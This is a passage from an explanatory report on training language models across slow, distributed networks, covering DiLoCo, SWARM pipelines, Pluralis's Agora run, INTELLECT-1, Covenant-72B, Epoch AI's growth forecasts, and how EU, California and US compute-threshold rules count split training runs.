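| One transfer | 800 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Time spent computing, H = 100, no overlap | 56% | 93% |
| Time spent computing, H = 500, no overlap | 86% | 98% |
| Time spent computing, H = 100, with overlap | 100% | 100% |

With overlap, the chips don't wait if the transfer takes less than the 1,000 seconds of computing. The 100 Mbps line is only just fast enough. But a ring all-reduce nearly doubles the traffic, so at that speed the exchange would take up to 1,600 seconds and the chips would compute only about 63 per cent of the time. At 1 Gbps the exchange would take 160 seconds, well within the computing time.

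Overlap also means updates arrive late. If the workers divide the model into eight fragments, as in Streaming DiLoCo, a ring exchange of one fragment takes about 200 seconds at 100 Mbps. That is 20 training steps, four times the recommended maximum. At 1 Gbps the delay is 2 steps.

Compression reduces the bandwidth requirement further but leaves the memory requirement unchanged. If workers send 0.78 per cent of the entries, as in one of the SparseLoCo tests, the message for a 72-billion-parameter model is about 0.8 GB and takes about a minute to send at 100 Mbps. With 20 workers, each must also receive the other 19 workers' messages, which takes 20 minutes at 100 Mbps or 2 minutes at 1 Gbps.

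Latency, the delay before data arrives regardless of the connection's bandwidth, hardly matters here. A ring all-reduce among eight workers has 14 stages. If each stage added a tenth of a second, latency would add 1.4 seconds to an exchange that takes minutes.

### Splitting the model across sites

Several sites can together hold a model that is too large for any one of them. According to Epoch AI, this lets machines with little memory take part without limiting the model's size. Long (2024) made an early case for this approach on behalf of Pluralis in *Decentralized Training Looms*, noting that one layer of Llama 3 70B takes up only about 2 GB. That figure covers only the parameters, at 16 bits each. Training the layer takes about 14 GB, which still fits on a 24 GB gaming card.

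The natural choice is pipeline parallelism, with a few consecutive layers at each site. But an ordinary pipeline runs at the speed of its slowest member and stops if any member leaves. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, solved this by having several workers hold each stage:

1. For each small batch of text, a coordinating program picks one worker at every stage. Faster workers get more batches.
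2. If a worker doesn't respond, the program sends the batch to another worker at the same stage.
3. Every few minutes, a worker moves from the least busy stage to the busiest one and downloads that stage's parameters.
4. Once a stage has processed enough text, its workers average their gradients and update their layers.

Training can continue as long as each stage has at least one worker. Ryabinin and colleagues replayed a 32-hour record of machines joining and leaving a real run. In the last hour, the pipeline ran at 89 per cent of the best possible speed when workers could change stages, and 45 per cent when they couldn't.

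### Why larger models suffer less from slow links

In a pipeline, workers exchange data for every batch, so a slow connection can leave them idle most of the time. Ryabinin and colleagues argue that this problem shrinks as models grow, and call the effect the square-cube law. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations, but the result has only n² numbers to send. In a transformer, the relevant size is the width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. Doubling the width doubles the data that passes between stages but roughly quadruples the computation in each layer.

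The table gives the share of time that V100 chips were busy, with 500 Mbps connections and one layer per server.

| Model width | No added latency | 100 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 18% | 3% |
| 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| 12,288 (as in GPT-3) | 82% | 60% |

Putting more layers on each server also helps keep the chips busy. With three layers per server and 8-bit messages, a model of width 4,096 used them 90 per cent of the time without added latency and 72 per cent with it.

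The law assumes that chip speed stays the same. A faster chip finishes its layers sooner and then waits for the network, so pipelines over the internet suit slower chips better. In one comparison, a fleet of T4s, which are slow and cheap, reached 92 per cent of the speed it would have had with a perfect network, while A100s reached only 66 per cent.

In their largest test, Ryabinin and colleagues trained a language model on 400 T4s for about four weeks. The model learned about as well as it did when trained conventionally on 128 A100s. But the 16 layers in each stage shared one set of parameters, so the model needed as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model while having only 1 billion parameters to synchronize. Without this sharing, the T4s reached less than half their ideal speed.

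A worker can also avoid splitting the model by keeping it in ordinary memory and loading pieces onto the chip as needed. This method was faster than SWARM for layers of width 4,096, taking 34 minutes per large batch compared with 44, but much slower for layers as wide as GPT-3's, taking 273 minutes compared with 168.

### Compressing the data between layers

In a model of width 5,120, a passage of 4,096 tokens produces 671 million bits at each boundary between stages if each number takes 32 bits, and sending them at 200 Mbps takes over 3 seconds. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) describes Pluralis's method for sending about a hundredth as much.

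Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total for each token. Pluralis restricts what the layers can add. Suppose the model has a width of four, and its layers may only add multiples of one permitted direction, (1, 2, 0, −1). A token starts as (5, 1, 3, 2), which every worker can look up. If the layers so far have added three times the permitted direction, the total is (8, 7, 3, −1). The sender transmits only the number 3, and the receiver reconstructs all four numbers exactly. Gradients travelling back through the pipeline are compressed in the same way. Real models have more permitted directions, and Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter model has about 51 for a width of 5,120.

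Ramasinghe and colleagues call the compression lossless. That is true of the transmission, but a restricted model might still learn less well than an unrestricted one. They report that it learns just as well, even with 80 Mbps connections, and that they trained an 8-billion-parameter model across four regions as successfully as over data-centre links. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) criticises the method for needing "intrusive constrained optimization", including a modified optimiser. Pluralis has since built the restriction into the shape of the weight matrices, so an ordinary optimiser works.

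### Fast and slow sites in one run

*Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches. A site with a good cluster holds a whole replica of the model. Owners of smaller machines form a group and split one replica between them as a pipeline, using Pluralis's compression. All the replicas synchronise with SparseLoCo every 50 steps.

They tested this with eight replicas of a 512-million-parameter model, each divided into four stages. Without compression, the loss was 2.73.

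| Reduction in data between stages | All replicas compressed | Half compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 2.84 | 2.82 |
| 99% | 2.96 | 2.94 |

Tuning the compression settings lowered the losses in the first row to 2.82 and 2.80. Leaving half of the replicas uncompressed should halve the bias that compression adds to the averaged update, but it reduced the extra loss by much less than half. The loss fell from 3.8 to 3.3 per cent above that of the uncompressed run at 87.5 per cent compression, and from 8.1 to 7.4 per cent above it at 99 per cent compression.

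These results are much less favourable than those of Ramasinghe and colleagues. One likely reason is that the model is small, so a 99 per cent reduction leaves it only 16 directions. Obeidi and colleagues also suggest that errors build up while workers train alone between synchronisations. In a simulation of a 70-billion-parameter model divided into four stages, an 87.5 per cent reduction kept the chips busy more than 97 per cent of the time with links of 100 Mbps to 1 Gbps. The simulation covers only speed, and nobody has measured how much quality a model of that size would lose.

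### Pluralis's 2026 run

Pluralis combined a SWARM-style pipeline with its own compression in a system called Agora. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report on its main test, which ran from 14 May to 23 June 2026. It produced Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. (Pluralis' *What is Agora?* gives 531.8 billion.)

The model had seven stages, and outside contributors could join the middle five. Each of these five stages had about 0.9 billion parameters, judging by the size of its messages, and needed about 14 GB of memory to train, compared with 138 GB for the whole model. A contributor needed a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of system RAM, a 200 Mbps connection and a latency of no more than 80 milliseconds.

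Workers holding the same stage averaged 5 per cent of their parameters in the background every 20 steps, instead of exchanging gradients. They averaged a different 5 per cent each time, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps. A new worker spent its first 400 steps only receiving these averages and another 100 warming up its optimiser. At about 50 seconds per step, it took seven hours to become a full participant.

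In total, 330 contributor machines took part, about 60 at a time. They joined 669 times and left 607 times. Many left at once around step 40,000, which disturbed the training loss, but it recovered within a few thousand steps. In separate tests with a smaller model, learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85 per cent of the workers completed each round of averaging.

Unlike in DiLoCo, latency mattered more than bandwidth. Connections faster than the 200 Mbps minimum made no difference, but the machines with the highest latency, which also tended to have slower cards, processed about 40 per cent fewer batches than those with the lowest. Relative to the rated speed of its chips, the run processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a conventional run of a similar model on H100s.

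Some features of the run make it weaker evidence for training on home computers:

- Pluralis ran 44 machines itself, including all those in the first and last stages, and only its machines computed the averages. If they all had the same cards as those two stages, Pluralis supplied over half of the rated computing power. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralised.
- The median contributor had 504 GB of ordinary memory, far more than a gaming PC, so many contributors were probably using servers.
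- The conventional run used to judge the model's quality had a slightly lower loss, but it stopped at 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. It also used the same compression, so it can't show what the compression cost.

Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) says this run used thousands of GPUs, but that figure may belong to an earlier run. Pluralis says that over 1,700 consumer GPUs helped train its 7.5-billion-parameter model in 2025, but that run covered only 36.6 billion tokens. In September 2026, Pluralis tested a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens, with workers passing data directly to one another instead of through coordinating machines.

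### The methods compared

| Method | Memory per site | Connection | If a site fails | Cost at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models that vote | One complete, smaller model | None during training | The group loses one voter | Every model runs for each answer, unless distilled |
| Specialists merged at the end | One complete model, partly frozen in some versions | One download and one upload | The group loses one subject | One model if averaged, more with several experts |
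| DiLoCo and SparseLoCo | One complete model with its optimiser (1.2 TB for 72 billion parameters) | Roughly 100 Mbps to 5 Gbps | The others wait, except in versions such as Decoupled DiLoCo | One model |
| Reinforcement learning, answers only | Parameters only (about 64 GB for 32 billion) | About 100 Mbps with small updates, more with full downloads | The group loses some answers | One model |
| Pipeline across sites | One stage (about 14 GB in Pluralis-8B) | At least 200 Mbps and low latency in Agora | Others at the same stage take over | One model, if someone collects all the stages |

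The condition in the last row matters because Pluralis wants no participant ever to hold the complete model. Users would then have to run the model across the network too. With seven stages and the contributors' median latency of 28 milliseconds, network delays alone would take about a fifth of a second per token, or over three minutes for a thousand-token answer.

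## Who can assemble enough computing power

Low-communication methods let a group train a model over a slower network, but the group still needs at least as many chips. Many owners can pool their chips, or one owner can link several sites. So far, pooled runs have used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest companies' runs.

### The largest pooled runs

The table lists the main attempts to train a language model from scratch over the internet. The FLOP figures come from the 6ND formula. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

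| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Who took part | Connection per site | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 30 providers, at most 14 servers at a time | 0.5 to 4 Gbps | 32.7 on MMLU |
| Consilience, first run (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants | Ordinary internet | 24.2 on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 participants, at most 20 at a time | 500 Mbps down, 110 Mbps up | 67.1 on MMLU |
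| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 outside machines and 44 of the company's own | At least 200 Mbps | Loss close to a conventional run's |

The MMLU scores are from *Covenant-72B*, which tested the first three models in the same way. Consilience, a project of the start-up Nous Research, did no better than guessing, although it used almost five times the compute of INTELLECT-1. The table leaves out INTELLECT-2 because it only refined an existing model, and Google's run across four regions because it had a single owner.

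### INTELLECT-1

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 42 days, from 10 October to 22 November 2024. The contributors included companies such as Hugging Face and individuals known only by their usernames. Each provided one or more servers with eight H100 GPUs. The run began with 4 servers and grew to 14, or 112 GPUs, in up to eight data centres on three continents.

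The method was DiLoCo with 100 inner steps per round and outer gradients rounded to 8 bits, which together cut traffic by a factor of 400. Every server trained alone for about 38 minutes. The time for the exchange depended on how far apart the servers were:

| Location of the servers | Median time to synchronise | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
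| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

In a ring all-reduce, the slowest connection limits the speed of the whole operation, and some normally fast connections slowed down for no obvious reason. Prime Intellect therefore ran a program that kept measuring the speed between every pair of servers and arranged the ring so that its slowest link was as fast as possible.

When a new server joined, the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it copied the model from one of them. Prime Intellect had tried letting the others keep training during the copy, but the new servers' loss then rose briefly, so it chose the more cautious approach. Training continued well when one server left at a time. When 4 of 12 servers dropped out at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

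The percentages in the table don't count these interruptions. The run had about 93,000 steps, which take 25 days at 38 minutes per hundred. Synchronising takes another 5 days even at the slowest median. The remaining 12 or so of the 42 days presumably went to newcomers, restarts and other pauses.

The finished model was roughly as good as Meta's first LLaMA models from 2023, which were trained on a similar amount of text. It scored 37.5 on MMLU when given five worked examples, compared with 35.1 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 46.9 for the 13-billion-parameter one. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 72.3, below both. The models were trained on different text, so these scores can't isolate how much performance was lost by training with little communication between workers. Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1 at about the same level as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventional model of the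 same period that used a similar amount of compute. By that comparison, the loss in performance was small.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI, the company behind *Covenant-72B*, let anyone with a server that had at least eight B200s take part. Participants joined through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power.

All participants trained for a fixed 20 minutes, which was 30 inner steps, and then exchanged outer gradients using SparseLoCo. They sent one entry in 64. Each took 14 bits, 2 for the value and 12 for its position, so a message was 146 times smaller than a full set of 32-bit outer gradients:

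(64 × 32 bits) / 14 bits ≈ 146

Participants had no direct connections to one another. They uploaded their messages to online storage, and everyone downloaded the ones chosen for that round.

The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the servers spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing. That seems too short for the stated limits of 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. A message for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, so at those speeds uploading it takes almost two and a half minutes and downloading 19 others takes ten minutes. The times would roughly fit if the limits applied to each of a server's eight GPUs. In that case, a participant needed a connection of several gigabits per second, which few homes have.

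### Checking contributions from strangers

A participant could submit random numbers, copy somebody else's work or try to spoil the model. A system called Gauntlet guarded against this, with a validator that scored the submissions and decided which ones to use:

1. It quickly checked every participant, for instance to see whether they were still active and had the current version of the model.
2. It applied the outer gradients of a few participants to the model and measured whether the loss on a small sample of text went down. It kept a running ranking, so one lucky or unlucky round mattered little.
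3. It compared the improvement on the text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. Someone who has really trained on the assigned text should help more there. Anyone who helped more on the other text got a negative score, since they had probably copied their submission.
4. It scaled the chosen submissions to the size of the median one, so that nobody could dominate the average by sending huge numbers.

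On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round, and the validator used 16.9 of the submissions. Part of the surplus was deliberate, so that a replacement was ready whenever a participant dropped out. The 94.5 per cent figure does not account for the 31 per cent of submitted work that went unused.

Open participation also made planning harder. Developers normally lower the learning rate on a schedule that depends on the length of the run. Fewer participants joined than expected, so Covenant AI had to hold the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps in the middle of the run to reach its target number of tokens.

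### What the model matches

The natural comparisons are two conventionally trained models of similar size, Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023 and the open research model K2.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion) | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
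| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |

Covenant-72B is slightly ahead on MMLU and mostly behind on the other tests. It used 57 per cent as much compute as Llama 2, but its training text was newer and more carefully filtered, which may have made up for losses from the training method. *Covenant-72B* describes the comparison as not fully controlled. After fine-tuning, the model solved 63.9 per cent of a set of school maths problems, compared with 52.2 per cent for Llama 2 and 79.0 per cent for K2.

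This model is well below the frontier. Llama 3 70B, which has been available for anyone to download since 2024, used 13 times as much compute.

### The claim of 107 billion parameters

0G Labs, a blockchain company, claims to have trained a larger model. In *Beyond Centralized Limits*, it says that its DiLoCoX system "has successfully trained a 107B parameter foundation model" over 1 Gbps connections. The technical paper, *DiLoCoX* (2025), by Qi, Zhu and colleagues at China Mobile and 0G, does not support this claim. It reports training the model for only 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The model reached a loss of 4.20, equivalent to a perplexity of 67, which is far too high for a useful language model.

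The hardware was 160 A800 GPUs, with software limiting their connections to 1 Gbps. They processed 3,728 tokens per second. At that speed, training on the compute-optimal 2.1 trillion tokens would take about 18 years.

0G's later announcements also suggest that the model was never finished. In March, CryptoDiffer's *0G Labs Begins Public Retrain of 107B Parameter AI Model* (2026) reported that the company had started retraining it in public. In May, 0G Labs' *0G's first proprietary AI model is live* (2026) described a different 35-billion-parameter model as the first that 0G had trained, deployed and served on its own system.

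The experiment is still useful as a test of speed. Qi and colleagues split each replica into pipeline stages because an A800 with 40 GB can't hold much of a 107-billion-parameter model. While the GPUs trained for one round, they exchanged the outer gradients from the previous round. The researchers also compressed these gradients to 4 bits per value and approximated each matrix by a product of two thinner ones.

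| Version | Loss after 4,000 steps | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 3.90 | 10.4 |
| DiLoCoX without compression | 4.02 | 1,168 |
| DiLoCoX without overlap | 4.15 | 2,197 |
| Full DiLoCoX | 4.20 | 3,728 |

The loss is 7.7 per cent higher, although the paper's abstract describes the drop in quality as negligible. The abstract also reports a 357-fold speedup, but this is relative to a method that nobody would choose for a 1 Gbps connection.

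### One owner with several sites

The largest companies have plenty of chips but struggle to power them in one place. Epoch AI projected in April 2025 that, if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch AI expected the chips and money to be available but said that 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors, is beyond the scale of any existing industrial site. Cooling and floor space also limit how many chips one site can hold.

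Companies are therefore building scale-across networks, which join different buildings, campuses or regions. Scale-up networks, by contrast, connect chips inside a tightly connected system, and scale-out networks connect servers inside a data centre. Google introduced its scale-across network, Virgo, in 2026 to treat a whole campus as one system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. Cisco and Marvell are developing routers, switching chips and optical links for these networks. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the semiconductor research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than 10 billion dollars with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

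More fibre does not shorten the delay caused by distance, and traffic between sites can get congested. But Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites, described in the first section, suggests that ordinary data parallelism can work despite both problems if the owner pays for enough bandwidth.

Even so, Epoch AI expected companies to build sites of several gigawatts before they split their runs. When it published the plan in October 2025, xAI intended to expand its Colossus site from 350 megawatts to 1.5 gigawatts, and OpenAI intended to expand its Abilene site from 240 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts. Each would then draw about as much power as the largest aluminium smelters. Single sites have kept growing since. Colossus 2 now has 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips working together, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. The Covenant-72B training run, by contrast, never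 used more than 20 participants at once, or 160 chips if each had the minimum of eight.

### Could pooled hardware catch up?

Epoch AI made the most careful attempt to answer this in December 2025. The argument has three parts:

1. Bandwidth will not stop pooled runs from growing, because developers have many ways of reducing traffic that they haven't yet combined.
2. The compute of the largest pooled run has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. Pooled runs were about 1,000 times smaller, so they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued.
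3. The trends will probably not continue for that long, because pooled projects will run out of hardware they can recruit.

Epoch AI concluded that pooled training was unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

The evidence since then supports the first part. Epoch AI calculated that stronger compression would allow a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1 to be trained over the same connections. Covenant-72B is 7.2 times the size of INTELLECT-1 and synchronised in far less time. Memory was a bigger obstacle. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, which is enough for INTELLECT-1 but only about half of what a 72-billion-parameter model needs. Covenant AI could train the larger model because newer servers have more memory, but it had to exclude anyone who didn't have one of those servers.

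The growth rate looks weaker. Epoch AI puts the total increase since 2020 at 600,000-fold. If the largest run in 2025 used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the starting point was about 10¹⁸, which a single H100 can do in under an hour. Fast growth is easy from such a low base. Covenant-72B used eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1 and came out 16 months later, a growth rate of about 5-fold a year, the same as at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but Pluralis's runs later in 2026 were smaller. If the training compute of frontier models has kept growing 5-fold a year, the gap is now nearer 4,000-fold than 1,000-fold.

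One of Epoch AI's figures also needs correcting. It says that the network training Covenant-72B achieved 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. The settings in *Covenant-72B* imply much less:

- 16.9 participants × 30 steps × 393,216 tokens ≈ 199 million tokens per round
- 199 million tokens × 6 × 72 billion parameters ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per round
- 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

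At this speed the run takes about 80 days, rather than the six it would have taken at Epoch AI's figure. The lower speed means the frontier data centre is over 4,000 times faster, which also fits better with the room for growth that Epoch AI estimates below.

### How much hardware could a project recruit?

Epoch AI uses two earlier projects as a guide. One is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins fold, which grew enormously during the COVID-19 pandemic. The other is Bitcoin. Epoch AI values the computers that secure it at about 30 billion dollars, enough to buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt.

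| | FLOP per second | FLOP in about 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10²³ |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| AI hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's | 3 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁷ |

From these, Epoch AI estimates that pooled networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and that with longer runs the compute could grow 50- to 5,000-fold. It says the current growth could therefore last three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Three to six years is the result for growth of 4-fold a year, the rate at which the gap would close. Fast growth would reach these limits well before pooled runs caught up, which strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion.

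Even the lower ceiling may be too high. Gensyn's *GPT@home* reports that Folding@home's computing power came from 2 million devices, so each contributed about 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP per second on average, a few hundredths of a per cent of what an eight-H100 server achieves in training. Such devices can run separate protein simulations, but hardly any could hold a copy of a large model. They could take part in a pipeline if their connections were good enough, or generate answers for reinforcement learning with a small model.

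Bitcoin is a better guide to how much computing power payment can attract. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that its network grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years. But much of that equipment belongs to companies with industrial sites, such as IREN, whose costs Epoch AI uses in its valuation. A training network that grew the same way might end up with a few large suppliers. Those suppliers could also rent their chips to an AI company, so the network would have to pay them at least as much as the AI company would.

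Epoch AI also counts 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips in the world. The largest site had less than 2 per cent of them at the time. Some of the rest must be idle at any moment, but Epoch AI does not estimate how much, and it expects pooled projects to get only a fraction of that idle capacity.

### Who gains most

Supporters of pooled training see it as a way to counter the power of big companies. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that the rising cost of training concentrates computing power in a few companies and states, which creates points of control and a risk of misuse. Open-source developers cannot match that power on their own, but a large enough pool might have more computing power than any single facility. The survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) says that community-driven training prevents monopolisation.

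The survey's own two case studies, INTELLECT-1 and Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, make this doubtful. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens with 16,000 H100s, using about 600 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1.

Pooling hardware has made it easier to take part in training a large model. Covenant-72B let strangers train one together without anyone's approval, and Covenant AI released the result under a free licence. But each participant needed a server with eight of what were then NVIDIA's newest chips, so participants were at least small businesses or well-funded enthusiasts. Pluralis accepts a single gaming card, but its run was only about an eighteenth as large.

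A single party could also have rented the computing power that was pooled to train Covenant-72B. The work that went into the model comes to about 260,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of 4 dollars an hour, renting the same chips in one data centre would cost roughly a million dollars and avoid the unused submissions and slow links. The pool's advantage was that no single party had to raise the money or give permission.

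The largest owners have less need of low-communication methods, because they can afford the fibre to train synchronously across sites, but they still benefit from them. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind and Meta have done much of the research, partly to reuse older chips and cope with failures. In Google's simulation of 1.2 million chips, which assumed a high failure rate, Decoupled DiLoCo raised goodput, the share of time spent on useful training, from 58 to 88 per cent. That gain is equivalent to adding 360,000 chips' worth of useful time, over 2,000 times the hardware used to train Covenant-72B.

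Mid-sized owners of computing power may gain the most relative to what they have. A telecoms company, a cloud provider or a government may own several clusters with thousands of chips each but no private fibre to join them. This probably helps explain why China Mobile worked on DiLoCoX, a method for combining existing clusters over slow links. Cursor was in a similar position when it trained Composer 2 in three regions because no single region had room. With a method like DiLoCo, such an owner could use its clusters as one, without having to recruit strangers, check their work or pay them.

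## How laws count training compute when the work is split

Some compute thresholds apply to a model and count all the FLOP used to train it, wherever the chips were. The laws in force in the European Union and California work this way. Other thresholds apply to the hardware in a single data centre or cluster, so an owner may avoid them by spreading the same hardware over several sites. The best-known threshold of this kind was in a US executive order that no longer applies.

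### The Executive Order's definition of a cluster

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, contained both kinds of rule. It told the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and from anyone who owned a large computing cluster. Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster had to meet three conditions:

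- Its machines stood together in a single data centre.
- Networking of more than 100 Gbit/s connected them, directly or through one another.
- Its theoretical maximum capacity for AI training was 10²⁰ operations per second.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second, so a cluster needed roughly 101,000 H100s to meet the third condition. Ten sites with 50,000 each would have had five times that capacity, but none would have been a reportable cluster, even if the owner had joined them with fast fibre.

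Under the second condition, an owner could have avoided the rule without a second site by dividing one huge building into ten groups of chips with slow links between them. Streaming DiLoCo needed only 1 to 5 Gbps between workers in simulations, so such links might have been fast enough for training. The order's other rule would still have covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether the chips were in one building or spread across several sites.

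President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### The laws in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider, usually whoever develops it and puts it on the market under their own name, must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text.

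The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the act in 2026, postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems.

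Providers may estimate their compute from the hardware they used:

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the chips' peak speed and U the average share of that speed they reached. The formula has no term for location. If chips join or leave during the run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds up the results. If the chips differ, H is their weighted average. The method therefore works for a pooled run just as it does for a single data centre.

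California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) by the law firm Orrick. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which PolicyRisk describes as those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before.

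New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 to cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above 100 million dollars. That version also covered models distilled from these if the distillation cost more than 5 million dollars. The state later amended the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

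Two of the pooled runs in the previous section, Covenant-72B and Consilience, exceeded the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, but none came near its higher threshold of 10²⁵. A run would need 21 times the compute of Covenant-72B to reach that higher threshold and about 210 times to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. If pooled runs kept growing 5-fold a year, as they did between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, they would cross the EU's higher threshold about two years after Covenant-72B and California's after a little over three.

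Both laws count reinforcement learning to some extent. SB 53 mentions it explicitly, and the European guidelines include the compute spent on generating private training data, even data that the developer later discards. On that reading, the total for a run like INTELLECT-2 includes the compute its scattered workers used to generate answers, which was over four times as much as the central cluster used.

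### Four ways to use the same hardware

Suppose ten owners each have enough hardware for 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the European threshold for systemic risk. How much compute counts under the guidelines depends on how the owners combine their work.

| What the owners do | FLOP counted per model | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Train one model together, synchronising it across ten sites | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
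| Train ten models that vote | 2 × 10²⁴, on the most natural reading | No |
| Train ten models and distil them into another | The new model's own training, plus generating private text for it | Only if that part is very large |
| Train ten specialists and merge their parameters | 2 × 10²⁵, plus the seed | Yes |

### One model across ten sites

Every inner step in DiLoCo contributes to the shared parameters, so the provider has to count the compute used in all of them. If anything, this rule is stricter on split runs than on conventional ones, because split runs need more compute to reach the same quality. If Epoch AI's rough estimate that training across 10,000 workers takes six times as much compute is right, a model trained that way with 10²⁵ FLOP would be about as good as a conventional one trained with 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

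Discarded work is harder to classify. Covenant AI left 31 per cent of its participants' submissions unused. The usual figure of 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP covers only the submissions that went into the model, and counting them all would give about 7 × 10²³. The guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded, because the developer had to generate it to select the rest, but they don't mention discarded updates. The larger total is 44 per cent above the smaller one, which exceeds the 30 per cent error the Commission allows in estimates.

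If one company owns all ten sites, it is the provider. If many owners pool their hardware, the guidelines usually treat the group's coordinator as the provider, or sometimes the group itself, and the Commission decides case by case. Covenant AI, rather than the 70 or more participants, would therefore probably be responsible for Covenant-72B in the EU. A provider outside the EU has the same duties if it puts the model on the EU market.

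The provider must estimate the compute before the main training run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Requiring an early estimate assumes that developers allocate their hardware in advance, which an open pool can't do reliably. Covenant AI, for example, had fewer participants than it expected. A coordinator whose first estimate is below the threshold has to keep checking the total during the run.

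The act is difficult to apply to a project without a coordinator. There has to be a provider, which must be a person, a company or some other body, and a website that only hosts the finished files doesn't qualify. The act also covers only models that someone supplies in the course of a commercial activity. If anonymous volunteers trained a model together and published it for free, it isn't clear who, if anyone, would have to notify the Commission.

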